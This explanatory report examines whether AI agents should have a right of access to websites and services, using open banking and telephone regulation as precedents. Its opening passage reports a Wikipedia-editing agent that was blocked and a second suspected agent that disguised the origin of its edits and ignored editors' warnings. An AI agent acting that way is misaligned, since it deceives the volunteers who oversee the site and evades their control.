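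Wikipedia prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. It has since banned AI-written article text more broadly, with exemptions for copyediting and translation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

Pattison and colleagues consider the block compatible with their principles. They would let people keep agents out of spaces meant for humans, but only in exceptional cases and with a concrete justification. Wikipedia has one, since Tom used up hours of volunteers' time. But Tom edited at a human pace, and at least one of its articles was good enough to pass a casual review. Much of the editors' distress came from the prospect of people no longer writing Wikipedia. A support group that simply wants human company would find it even harder to show measurable harm, and it seems wrong to require that.

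Tom's account disclosed that it was an agent, and editors blocked it. Two weeks later, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had disguised where its edits came from and ignored their warnings. If services ban every agent that identifies itself, operators will hide their agents, so services are unlikely to get honest identification unless they let in some of the agents that provide it.

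### Three blocks put to the test

Pattison and colleagues borrow their proportionality test from constitutional law. A restriction passes if it helps achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and its drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits.

A ban on all agents can pass the test if the site is small enough. *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent* is a notice on Wandering Thoughts, a personal technical blog that blocks every AI agent after extensive abuse by crawlers. The ban is imperfect because crawlers can disguise themselves, but one blogger can hardly be expected to vet agents, and readers can still open the page themselves. The same ban by Ana's airline would fail, because an airline has the staff to try milder measures, such as requiring agents to identify themselves.

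A rate limit, which caps how many requests an agent can make in a given time, passes easily if the problem is server load. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, plans tiered access and enforceable limits for automated traffic, with priority for humans. But if the airline allowed only one page a minute, Ana's session might expire before her agent finished, which would amount to a ban. A single limit for all Muse users would be just as bad, since millions of people would share it. A separate limit for each user would avoid this.

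A ban that spares the service's own agent is much harder to justify. Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Server load is a weak reason to block Meta's agent, because Amazon's own agent adds to the load too. Security is a better reason, because Amazon knows how its own agent handles passwords and can't easily inspect Meta's. But Amazon could publish its security requirements and admit any agent that meets them. If it still refused an agent that met them, security would look like a pretext for protecting its own product, which Pattison and colleagues rule out as a reason.

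Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also called outside agents "still not great, nor more convenient". On November 17, Jassy said Amazon might still admit them if they offered a good customer experience, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026). But customers can judge convenience for themselves and stop using an agent that shops badly. Unless Amazon can show that outside agents do it real harm, such as by causing many more returns, its ban fails the test. As Perplexity has pointed out, Amazon's own AI completes purchases on other retailers' sites, so Amazon is in a poor position to object to automated shopping in general.

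### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Services could measure how many pages agents load for each task, and auditors could check what data the agents' providers keep. If agents put little load on services and their providers handled data carefully, the objections about load and scraping would be much weaker. The News/Media Alliance could still maintain that an owner may refuse an agent without giving a reason, and Pattison and colleagues would still answer that anyone with power over what other people may lawfully do owes them a reason. Traffic data can't settle that disagreement about values, or whether a support group may exclude agents simply because its members prefer people.

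The dispute over advertising is partly factual and partly moral. Publishers can measure how much revenue they lose when readers send agents, but they can't settle by measurement whether readers owe them attention in return for free articles.

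## What happened when banks were made to open their accounts?

"Open banking" usually refers to laws and standards that let people share their bank data with other companies, or pay through them. It is a close precedent for giving AI agents a right of access, because banks had to admit companies that many banks would rather have kept out. Those companies did gain access, but their right to connect was much less useful when the connection was slow or kept failing. In the US, the dispute is now mostly about the price of access.

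### How an outsider gets in

Suppose Ana has accounts at two European banks and wants one app to show both balances and pay a bill. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, created two kinds of licensed firm that can help her. An account information service has read access and gathers balances and transactions from several banks. A payment initiation service has narrow write access, which lets it instruct a bank to pay. The bank still holds and moves the money, as Divissenko and D'Amico explain in *Implementing Interoperability* (2025).

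The firm first identifies itself to the bank. Ana then proves to the bank that she is the customer and agrees to the access, and the bank releases the data or makes the payment. Banks must provide this access for any payment account that customers can use online. They can't require the firm to sign a contract, so in practice they can't charge it for access.

A firm that initiates payments needs at least €50,000 in capital and insurance against claims, while one that only reads data needs the insurance but not the capital. Before Ana's agent can use these channels, its provider must get a licence or work through a firm that has one.

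Other countries made different choices:

| | EU: PSD2 | UK: order of 2017 | Australia: Consumer Data Right | US: rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must open | All providers of online payment accounts | Nine large banks (PSD2's rules covered the others) | Nearly all banks, starting with the four largest | Banks, card issuers and payment apps, except small banks |
| What they open | Account data and payments | Account data and payments | Account data; actions possible since 2024, if a minister approves them | Account data, including the details needed for a payment |
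| Who may enter | Firms licensed by a national regulator | Firms licensed by the UK's financial regulator | Firms accredited by the competition regulator, and their partners | Any firm the customer authorises, if it accepts limits on using the data |
| Price | Free | Free | Free for required data | Free |
| Technical standard | Left to industry | One for all nine | One for everyone | Left to industry |
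| Who checks the interface | National regulators | A trustee reporting to the competition regulator | The competition regulator | The consumer finance regulator |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority issued its order after concluding in 2016 that the biggest banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. It made nine of them fund a new body to write one standard and help enforce it.

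Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives US consumers a right to their own financial data in electronic form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule implementing this right until October 2024, and no bank has had to comply with it yet.

### A right to a bad connection

Under PSD2, regulators set minimum requirements for banks' APIs and left the format to industry, because they worried that a fixed standard would hold back innovation. The Berlin Group, made up of about 25 institutions, wrote one of the most common standards, and banks in several countries built national ones. Firms that wanted to reach customers across Europe often had to build a separate connection to every bank. According to Divissenko and D'Amico, these firms complained that the APIs differed greatly even among banks that claimed to use the same standard.

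Many of the APIs also worked badly. They were sometimes unavailable, and firms often did not get correct updates on scheduled payments. A shop that can't tell whether a payment will go through has good reason to prefer a card. Some banks also gave customers more chances to give up by adding steps, such as sending them to a separate web page to log in and confirm again what they had already agreed to.

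A bank that builds an excellent API spends its own money to help its competitors, so it has little reason to do more than the law requires. Many in the industry blame this lack of incentive, more than the lack of a single standard, for banks' poor APIs. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank regulators, ran a working group on the problem from 2019 to 2021 and told national regulators to remove the obstacles, but many remained.

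The EU's main fix is the Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2 and apply directly in every member state, so national governments will no longer write their own versions. EU governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). At the start of November, the European Parliament still had to approve it. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026, *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*), so banks are unlikely to face the new duties before autumn 2028.

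The final text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, requires a bank's API to be available at least as often as the bank's own website and app, and to perform at least as well. Banks will have to publish quarterly statistics on availability and performance. The API must also show the payment account data that customers can see on the website and app, a requirement known as data parity. Planned outages should normally fall between midnight and 6 a.m., with a month's notice. A bank must treat a payment order that arrives through an outside firm as it would treat the same order from the customer, unless it has an objective reason not to, such as a serious suspicion of fraud.

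This is a good benchmark because a bank can't lower it without annoying its own customers. It would also help AI agents that have to rely on APIs. But the European Banking Authority still has to write the detailed standards, and regulators have to enforce them, which is where PSD2 failed.

### Should outsiders keep a way round the API?

Before PSD2, many fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) reached bank accounts by screen scraping. In early 2017, the European Banking Authority drafted rules that would have made them use a bank's API wherever the bank offered one. Fintechs protested that a bank could then shut them out by running its API badly. As a compromise, the European Commission proposed letting licensed firms log in through the customer website if the API failed, as long as they identified themselves.

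The banking authority objected, partly because banks would have to maintain two access channels. The final rules kept the fallback but let national regulators exempt banks whose APIs worked well. In theory, the exemption gave banks a reason to build good APIs, because it would spare them the cost of the fallback.

Divissenko and D'Amico find that, in practice, the combination of weak APIs and fallbacks led to inconsistent implementation and weak enforcement. Banks continued to oppose the fallback. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2024) welcomed the move to APIs alone and asked legislators to make clear that banks did not have to provide "new or permanent contingency access".

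The banks largely got their way in the Payment Services Regulation, which ends the permanent fallback and makes a dedicated interface compulsory, with exemptions for some banks, such as very small ones. Its final text states that screen scraping, which it describes as access without proper identification, should never happen. An outside firm whose connection fails must therefore mostly wait for the bank to repair it. This seems fair only if regulators punish banks for long failures. PSD2 gives little evidence that they will, since some national regulators never reviewed the poor APIs in their own countries. That lack of review also means PSD2 was hardly a fair test of the fallback.

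The ban could also apply to AI agents that use screen automation. If an agent in the cloud logs in to Ana's bank and reports what she spent last month, its provider does much the same job as an account information service, so the provider would presumably need a licence and have to use the API. An agent in Ana's own browser is harder to classify. A regulator would have to decide whether Ana or the provider was accessing the account, as the judges did in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

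Australia has not banned screen scraping, although its Treasury consulted on a ban in 2023. The US rule would not have forbidden scraping outright, but banks could not have met their duties under the rule by letting firms scrape.

Scraping mattered most in the US, where outside companies had no working right of access. The CFPB estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million Americans had let a company access their account data. Much of this access began with customers sharing their passwords. Banks later signed agreements to provide APIs, probably in part because the alternative was more scraping. Being able to bypass an API can therefore give outside companies some bargaining power, even if the method is insecure and they would rather not use it.

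### Did one standard work better?

Several of the nine UK banks ordered to open their accounts missed the January 2018 deadline, and the last of the nine finished the required work only in 2024. But usage has grown quickly. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard, counted 13.3 million active users in March 2025, up 40% in a year, and more than 15 million by July. These counts probably include some people twice, because many people use more than one app. People and businesses made 31 million open banking payments in March 2025, up 70% in a year but still fewer than one in 100 UK payments.

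Divissenko and D'Amico conclude that PSD2 "largely failed" to bring about EU-wide use of open banking. They blame the lack of interoperable standards and the poor quality of the banks' interfaces. The UK avoided the first problem by requiring a common standard, and it reduced the second by having one body test the banks' interfaces and publish figures on their speed and availability. The UK also had an easier job because nine banks held most of the country's current accounts, while the EU had thousands of banks in more than two dozen countries.

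Australia also imposed one standard on everyone, and few people used it. Only 0.31% of bank customers were actively sharing data at the end of 2023, according to Accenture's review for the Australian Banking Association, which also estimated that the industry had spent A$1.5 billion on the scheme. The banks that commissioned the review wanted lighter rules, but the usage figure is so low that some bias would hardly change the conclusion.

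Several things may explain the difference. Australia's scheme let outsiders read data but not make the payments that drove much of the UK's growth. Accreditation was expensive, and companies could avoid it by continuing to scrape. Data quality was also a problem. In 2025, National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties after the competition regulator alleged that it had left out or misreported customers' credit limits when accredited firms requested them. A lending app that relies on the wrong limit may turn down someone it should have accepted.

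A common standard probably helped the UK, but it isn't enough. Third parties also need something useful to do with their connection to bank accounts, and a regulator that notices when the connection breaks.

The UK has not decided who will run the system in the long term. The nine banks have paid for the standards body under an order meant to fix a particular competition problem. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, has published an assessment of two proposals for a body to succeed it, and one came out ahead in every category, according to Lehtmets (2026), in *OpenAI just made the case for FIDA. Is the EU listening?*.

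### Who should pay for access?

European banks have long complained that they must build and maintain APIs for companies that pay them nothing. The European Banking Federation argues that payments law should allow compensation, as the EU's other data-sharing laws do. The new regulation rejects this on the grounds that outside firms built their businesses on free access, and that charging them now could threaten their services and the competition they bring.

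Banks may charge for anything beyond the required minimum, through what the industry calls premium APIs. The regulation's example is a series of future payments whose amounts vary. Charging gives banks a reason to develop new functions, but also to keep the free ones basic. They have less room to restrict free data, because data parity requires them to give outsiders free access to any payment account data that customers can see on the bank's website.

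In the US, where no such rule applied, the bank JPMorgan Chase sent aggregators a list of prices in July 2025 for data they had been getting free. Aggregators are companies that connect to many services and sell access to them through a single connection, and many apps use them to reach banks. Forbes reported that the fees would cost Plaid, the best-known aggregator, about $300 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of its 2024 revenue.

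JPMorgan argued that aggregators were overloading its systems. CNBC reported that the bank counted 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and said customers had started only 13% of them. The rest mostly came from apps refreshing their data in the background. Some of that traffic is surely wasteful, but a customer may want an app to check their balance in the background so it can warn them before they go overdrawn.

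A modest fee would discourage pointless requests. But JPMorgan could charge far more than the data costs to provide, because it competes with many of the apps that would end up paying, and they can't get a Chase customer's data from any other bank. A cap based on cost would prevent this, but someone would have to work out the cost. CNBC reported that by November 2025, JPMorgan had signed paid agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests, at lower prices than it first proposed.

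The 2024 rule would have banned such fees. A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued on the day the CFPB issued it. They argued, among other things, that an ordinary company the customer has picked in an app has no right to the data. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual", and they read this as covering only someone with a special duty to the customer, like a trustee. If courts agreed, most providers of AI agents would probably have no right to the data either, unless they accepted a similar duty of loyalty.

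In 2025, after the Trump administration took office, the CFPB stopped defending the rule and told the court it was unlawful. It then decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 the judge barred it from enforcing the old version until it finished the rewrite. By August 2026 the administration was reviewing a new proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on fees. Lawyers and other experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the new rule treated fees, according to Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

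Meanwhile, major US banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, and lawyers expect that to end up in court as well.

### Did competition follow?

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 168 countries, 49 of which had adopted an open banking policy, and finds that the number of venture capital deals in fintechs rose by roughly half after adoption.

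This is good evidence that investors expected open banking to help new companies. It is weaker evidence about customers, because more investment does not necessarily mean cheaper loans. Countries also chose when to adopt open banking, and the paper found that those where people trusted fintechs were more likely to adopt it, so some of them might have had a fintech boom anyway. The paper also uses detailed UK data to study customers more directly. It finds that consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and that small businesses formed new relationships with fintech lenders.

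Shared data can also hurt borrowers, at least in theory. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models a bank and a fintech that compete to lend. Each tests applicants but sometimes fails to spot one who won't repay, so it risks winning a customer only because its rival has spotted a problem.

In a made-up example, 80 of 100 applicants will repay. The bank and the fintech each independently spot half of the 20 who won't, and they split the applicants whom both approve. The bank ends up with 40 good borrowers and, on average, 7.5 bad ones. Now the fintech gets the bank's data, combines it with better software and spots 90% of the bad applicants. The bank still has 40 good borrowers but 9.5 bad ones, because it lends to more of the people the fintech rejects. The fintech has only 1.5 bad ones. The bank has to raise its rates or lend to fewer people, and once it does, the fintech can charge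 more too.

Borrowers gain from sharing their bank data when it helps a fintech lender that starts far behind the bank catch up, because the two then compete harder. They lose when the data pushes the fintech well ahead. He, Huang and Zhou show that all borrowers can end up worse off, even though each is free not to share. Refusing doesn't protect them much, because lenders may assume that anyone who keeps their data private is a poor credit risk.

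Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* (2023) partly tests the pessimistic story, using loan applications to a large German online lender. Applicants who shared their bank data were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest, whatever their credit score. Riskier applicants were also more willing to share, while lenders in the pessimistic story would assume the opposite. But one lender's records can't show whether banks raised their rates in response, or what happened to people who refused to share and borrowed elsewhere. The pessimistic result is still possible, but nobody has shown that it is common.

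### Beyond payment accounts

PSD2 covers only payment accounts. In 2023 the European Commission proposed the Financial Data Access regulation (FIDA), which would extend data sharing to more of people's finances. This broader sharing, known as open finance, can cover savings, mortgages, pensions, investments and insurance, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and open finance* (2026). Under FIDA, companies that hold the data could charge for it, and would have to join schemes that set common standards.

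The FIDA proposal still exists but has stalled. In April 2026 the EU's institutions signed a list of laws they intend to agree on by the end of 2027, and Lehtmets points out that FIDA isn't on it.

In May 2026, OpenAI let some US subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, which reaches more than 12,000 institutions. Lehtmets argues that an AI assistant in Europe would have to negotiate access one institution at a time, because no European aggregator has Plaid's reach. That is true of pensions and insurance, but PSD2 already gives licensed firms access to payment accounts without a contract. Plaid built its reach in the US without a working mandate that banks share data, and JPMorgan was later able to charge it for access.

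Even if FIDA passes, some of the largest agent providers may not benefit. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that EU negotiators were preparing to exclude gatekeepers, the very large platforms that have special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The fear is that companies like Google and Meta would add financial data to what they already know about people. The OECD notes a drawback of excluding them: fewer companies could use the data to build new products.

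Australia went further in a 2024 law that extends the Consumer Data Right from reading data to "action initiation", which could include making a payment, opening an account or switching energy supplier. The law regulates the instruction, while existing rules still govern the action itself. A bank must generally carry out a customer's valid request passed on by an accredited firm if it would have done so for the customer directly. This is close to the delegation principle that Pattison and colleagues propose for AI agents, except that the firm must be accredited. However, a minister must first declare which kinds of action the law covers, and no minister had declared any by late 2025.

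### What carries over to platforms

Divissenko and D'Amico compare PSD2 with the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to make some of their products work with other companies' products. For example, messaging apps such as WhatsApp must connect to smaller rivals that ask, and phone operating systems must open certain features to outside developers. Like PSD2, the DMA sets broad requirements and leaves most of the technical choices to the companies that must provide access.

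Their main advice is to decide early whether to impose a common standard. By the time the EU reviewed PSD2, banks had already paid for several competing standards, and the Commission concluded that moving everyone to a new one would cost too much. Opponents also argued that a single standard would slow improvements, since a bank might have to wait for the standard to include a new function before offering it. That objection has some force for AI agents, whose abilities change every few months.

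They also want the Commission to specify how well an interface must work, and to prescribe parts of its design so that gatekeepers can't discourage users with confusing consent screens. The Commission is better placed to enforce this than it was with banks, because it enforces the DMA itself and can order an individual gatekeeper to take specific measures. Enforcement of PSD2 depended on national regulators, some of whom did little.

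The comparison has limits. Payment accounts are much alike, so one standard could cover nearly everything outsiders want from them. Phones, shops and messaging apps have far less in common. But there are only a few gatekeepers, so building a separate connection to each is much less work than connecting to thousands of banks.

The larger difference between open banking and the DMA is who decides which outside firms are safe. In open banking, a regulator licenses them, so a bank can't refuse a firm merely by claiming not to trust it. The DMA has no general licence for the companies it helps, and it lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate steps to protect their systems. A phone maker can therefore object to a rival's agent on security grounds, and the Commission then has to decide whether the objection is genuine.

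## What did telephone regulation settle about access and consent?

A phone maker that calls a rival's agent unsafe is making an argument AT&T used for decades. Until its break-up in 1984, AT&T ran most of the US telephone network, and for much of that time its terms of service banned equipment it had not supplied. Regulators eventually settled that dispute by letting customers connect any device that passes a published test of harm to the network. They have had more trouble with consent. A company may falsely claim to act for a customer, and regulators have been working out since the 1980s what proof to require.

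### Who decides what plugs into the network?

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. AT&T banned it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sided with AT&T. In 1956 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC. Customers could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, so the judges saw no good reason to forbid a device that did it for them. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Pattison and colleagues make a similar argument for agents, reasoning that because Ana may change her flight by hand, she may use a tool to do it.

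AT&T then rewrote its terms, but it still banned devices that connected its network to anything else. One of these was the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter's company had sold since 1959. When an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, the caller could talk to someone on a mobile radio. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) records AT&T's defence that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the makers of that equipment would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete.

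The FCC rejected both arguments. It found that the Carterfone did no harm, and that the ban was discriminatory because the phone companies allowed their own connecting devices. A hearing examiner had proposed allowing the Carterfone but keeping the general ban. The FCC struck down the ban, partly because other manufacturers would otherwise have had to fight the same case. Phone companies could still exclude harmful devices and set reasonable standards. If they improved the network, owners of old devices would have to adapt them or stop using them.

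The Carterfone decision left the phone companies to write the standards for connecting outside devices. AT&T's next terms made customers connect many of these devices through a protective unit that AT&T supplied. They also banned customers from using their own equipment to signal to the network. Critics complained to the FCC that AT&T was again assuming in advance that outside devices would cause harm. In 1973, state regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had damaged the quality of service, according to History of Computer Communications. But their data came from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision.

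In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme that took the decision about which devices could connect away from the phone companies. A manufacturer had its device tested against published limits and registered it, and customers could then plug it in without AT&T's protective unit. The rules define harm as danger to phone company staff, damage to equipment, faults in billing machines, or worse service for anyone except the device's user and the other party to the call. Court challenges delayed the programme, so about two decades passed between the Hush-A-Phone ruling and a working system.

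The definition leaves out harm to the user. AT&T could not stop someone from buying a crackly telephone. By that standard, Amazon could not exclude Meta's agent merely because the agent was inconvenient.

### An agent can pass the test and still misbehave

A telephone performs one narrow function, so engineers can measure the voltage it puts on the line and be fairly sure that the next million units will behave the same way. An agent's behaviour is open-ended because it depends on what the user asks, what the agent reads along the way, and the model it runs on, which the provider may replace next month. A laboratory can check whether an agent identifies itself and respects a rate limit, but it can't test every booking the agent might make.

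The telephone test did not cover behaviour. A machine that rings thousands of homes at dinner time can pass every electrical check. Congress restricted automated calls separately, in a 1991 law. Regulators could likewise test how an agent affects a service's systems and write separate rules for what it does there.

The electrical test for telephones addressed most of AT&T's reasonable concerns. An airline, by contrast, might accept that an agent puts little load on its website and still fear that the agent will reserve 50 seats and cancel 49. A certificate for AI agents would therefore have to cover some conduct, or leave services free to refuse agents that abuse their access.

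### Connecting to a network or renting its parts

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. It required every carrier to interconnect, so a new company's customers could call everyone else. The old local monopolies also had to lease parts of their networks, such as the wire into each home, at prices based on cost, a duty known as unbundling. The *Trinko* case arose from complaints that Verizon had carried out this duty badly.

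The FCC based the lease prices on what each part would cost in an efficient modern network, rather than on what the monopolies had spent. The Supreme Court upheld that formula in 2002. But the FCC also had to decide which parts competitors needed, and courts found fault with its decisions in 1999, 2002 and 2004. By then competitors served roughly 17 million lines by leasing everything from the wire to the switch. The monopolies complained that these competitors were building nothing, while the competitors said they needed customers before they could afford to build. In 2005 the FCC ended this arrangement by no longer requiring the monopolies to lease switches for ordinary phone service.

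Interconnection lasted better, probably because regulators had much less to price, only the handover of a call. Even that charge caused problems in the 1990s, when new carriers signed up dial-up internet providers, which received very long calls and made almost none. The carriers collected a fee for every minute of those calls. In 2011 the FCC began moving these charges towards zero, so that each company would recover its costs from its own customers.

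A rule that lets Ana's agent buy an airline ticket at the price Ana would pay resembles interconnection. The airline already sets that price, so no regulator has to. Requiring Amazon to lease its warehouses or product rankings to Meta at cost would revive the arguments over unbundling. Bank data falls between the two because banks have no ordinary retail price for it, which is partly why JPMorgan's fees are so hard to judge.

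### Taking the number along

The 1996 Act also required number portability, which lets customers keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. A shared database records which carrier serves each transferred number, and carriers check it before connecting a call. US mobile carriers have had to offer portability since November 2003.

Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that US wireless prices fell after number portability began, but mostly for heavy users. The average price of plans with the fewest minutes fell by about 1%, compared with nearly 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Someone paying for a large plan has more to gain from shopping around.

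The effect also depends on how easy it is to switch. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found lower prices and more switching where a transfer took five days or less, but no such benefit where it took longer. Slow transfers undermined portability much as unreliable APIs undermined open banking in Europe.

Number portability can even help the largest company. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006) found in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* that Hong Kong's mobile market became more concentrated after portability arrived in 1999. They explain this with a model in which calls within a network are cheaper than calls to other networks, so once people can keep their numbers, many move to the network where most of their friends already are.

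Agent providers could see either effect. If Ana could take her saved preferences and permissions from Muse to a rival, Meta would have to work harder to keep her. But if Muse works with more shops than its rivals do, easier switching might bring Meta more customers than it loses.

### How does a company prove that the customer said yes?

After AT&T's break-up, Americans could choose a long-distance company separately from their local one. The new long-distance company told the local company about the switch, which the local company then carried out. Some long-distance companies submitted switches that customers had never requested, a fraud known as slamming. The FCC handled 8,761 complaints about it in 1995 and 20,475 in 1997, according to the FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025).

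An airline that hears from Ana's agent is in roughly the local company's position. It has an instruction from an outsider, who says the customer wants it. The FCC decided that the outsider must hold proof in one of four forms:

- a signed letter of agency, which is a written or electronic authorisation from the customer
- a call to a toll-free number that records the number the customer is calling from
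- a recorded conversation between the customer and an independent verifier
- any procedure that a state has approved for switches within that state

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the verifier to use the same language as the sales call and record the entire verification conversation. The carrier must keep the recording for at least two years. Customers could also freeze their choice of carrier to block unauthorised switches.

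A recording can still be poor proof of consent. In a case described by the FCC (2019), the company USTLD produced recordings of its customers' consent, but the FCC still found violations, noting that agreeing to change one's service is not the same as agreeing to change carrier. Ana's agent could run into the same problem, because if she approves "updating the booking", she has not clearly approved a €190 charge.

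Customers can also give clear consent because someone has lied to them. One telemarketer told a Verizon customer that Verizon had gone out of business. A properly recorded "yes" means little after a lie like that, so in 2018 the FCC explicitly banned misrepresentation in sales calls.

The FCC's rules make slammers pay more than a refund. A slammer that has collected $100 from a customer, for example, must pay $150 to the customer's proper carrier, which passes $50 on to the customer. Customers who have not yet paid owe nothing for the first 30 days after the switch. The slammer therefore loses money on every victim it has to compensate, but if it compensates fewer than two in three, it still comes out ahead, ignoring its costs. The FCC has also fined slammers, which helps to remove that remaining profit.

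Slamming has since almost disappeared. The FCC issued more than 1,500 slamming orders in 2003 and none in 2025 as of July. The rules probably explain some of the decline, but few Americans still buy long-distance service separately, so there are also far fewer accounts to switch without consent. The rules never covered switches to internet phone services, which account for most complaints in recent years.

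In July 2025 the FCC proposed dropping the four forms. Carriers could design their own reasonable procedures, but in a dispute they would have to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that they had followed those procedures and had not misled the customer. This approach would suit agents better than a fixed list, since few users would want to talk to an independent verifier before each purchase. It also puts the burden of proof on the company that designs the procedure and keeps the records.

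In a related fraud, called cramming, outside companies put unauthorised charges on people's phone bills. The phone company generally received no proof that the customer had agreed. It earned a fee for the billing and another for each complaint it handled, so it had little reason to check. Banks and shops that earn money from agents' purchases could also have little reason to check that the customer agreed.

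### What a signed call vouches for

Slamming rules require proof that the customer agreed. Phone companies also need to check whether callers are entitled to use the numbers they display, because scammers often fake them. The US system for this is called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts adds a digital signature containing its name, the caller's number and a grade for how much it knows about the caller's right to use that number. The company receiving the call checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

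| Grade | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network |

None of the grades vouches for what the caller says. A debt-relief scam that rents its own number can properly earn an A.

Some phone companies have given calls an A, the top grade, without checking the caller's right to use the number shown. In January 2024, Lingo Telecom gave an A to calls that imitated President Biden's voice and showed a number the caller had no right to use. Lingo had relied on its customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). Banks' trade groups told the FCC that companies signing calls generally don't verify that callers have the right to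 use their numbers.

The grades carry some information. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Robocalls, meaning automated calls, made up 1.6% of calls graded A, 3.8% of those graded B and 7.8% of those graded C. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. A good grade from an unreliable company is weak evidence, so the receiving company also needs to know who signed the call.

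Only 54.8% of calls in that data arrived with a signature, more than five years after large carriers had to start signing. Signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature if it passes through older equipment. The FCC worries that some companies deliberately route calls that way. Between large carriers, 84% of calls were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), which sells call-screening services.

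Robocalls remain common despite signing. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received just over 50 billion robocalls in 2021, when large carriers had to begin signing, and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, and there might have been more robocalls without signatures. Signatures also help investigators trace a call to the company that let it in. An industry body can then withdraw that company's right to sign. STI-GA (2026), which sets the policy, reports that many companies joined or left the list in 2025 after FCC orders.

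In May 2026 the FCC proposed to ban knowingly false grades and to require better evidence that a customer may use a number. It also wants to stop companies from selling higher grades, though it asked for evidence on whether this happens. Providers that sign for web agents will face the same temptation, because vouching for more agents will attract more customers.

### WhatsApp gets its first connections

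Article 7 of the DMA extends the old interconnection duty to messaging apps. A gatekeeper must publish its technical terms and connect any rival that makes a reasonable request, free of charge and within three months, according to the European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability*. The duty currently covers only Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. For WhatsApp, it has applied to messages between two people since March 2024 and to group chats since September 2025. It will apply to voice and video calls from September 2027.

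The first two apps connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) names them as BirdyChat and Haiket, both small start-ups. Other messaging companies had shown interest but not connected by April 2026, according to a Commission staff paper circulated by the Council of the EU. Signal and Threema, both known for privacy, have said they don't want to connect because they can't be sure how Meta would treat their users' data.

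WhatsApp also keeps outside chats switched off by default. A reviewer for the online shop Galaxus' magazine complains in *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing* that a BirdyChat user can reach a friend on WhatsApp only after the friend changes the settings. Some people will want protection from spam, so a choice is reasonable. But nobody has to change a setting before taking a call from another phone network, and a new phone company would have struggled to find customers if they did.

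The DMA also required the Commission to consider extending Article 7 to social networks. The Commission decided in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) that this was too early. A study it commissioned found that connecting social networks would be harder than connecting messaging apps, and that demand was limited. The Commission also wanted more experience with messaging first. *DMA@2 Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, likewise saw no need to extend the duty. EFF's *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech’s* (2026) criticises the decision, arguing that an extension would let people move to a network with better privacy and stay in touch with friends on the old one.

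The study also found that consumers were more interested in letting outside companies offer services inside a social network, such as content moderation, than in messaging friends on other networks. FOTI's *Opening Social Media* (2026) argues for a duty to allow such services, based on the one the DMA already places on phone operating systems.

An agent needs that second kind of access. Under Article 7, an agent provider with its own messaging app could ask Meta for a connection that would let Ana write to friends on WhatsApp from the provider's app. Her agent still couldn't open her WhatsApp account to find the message in which a friend offered to meet her at the airport.

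## What have smart-home standards opened, and what stays closed?

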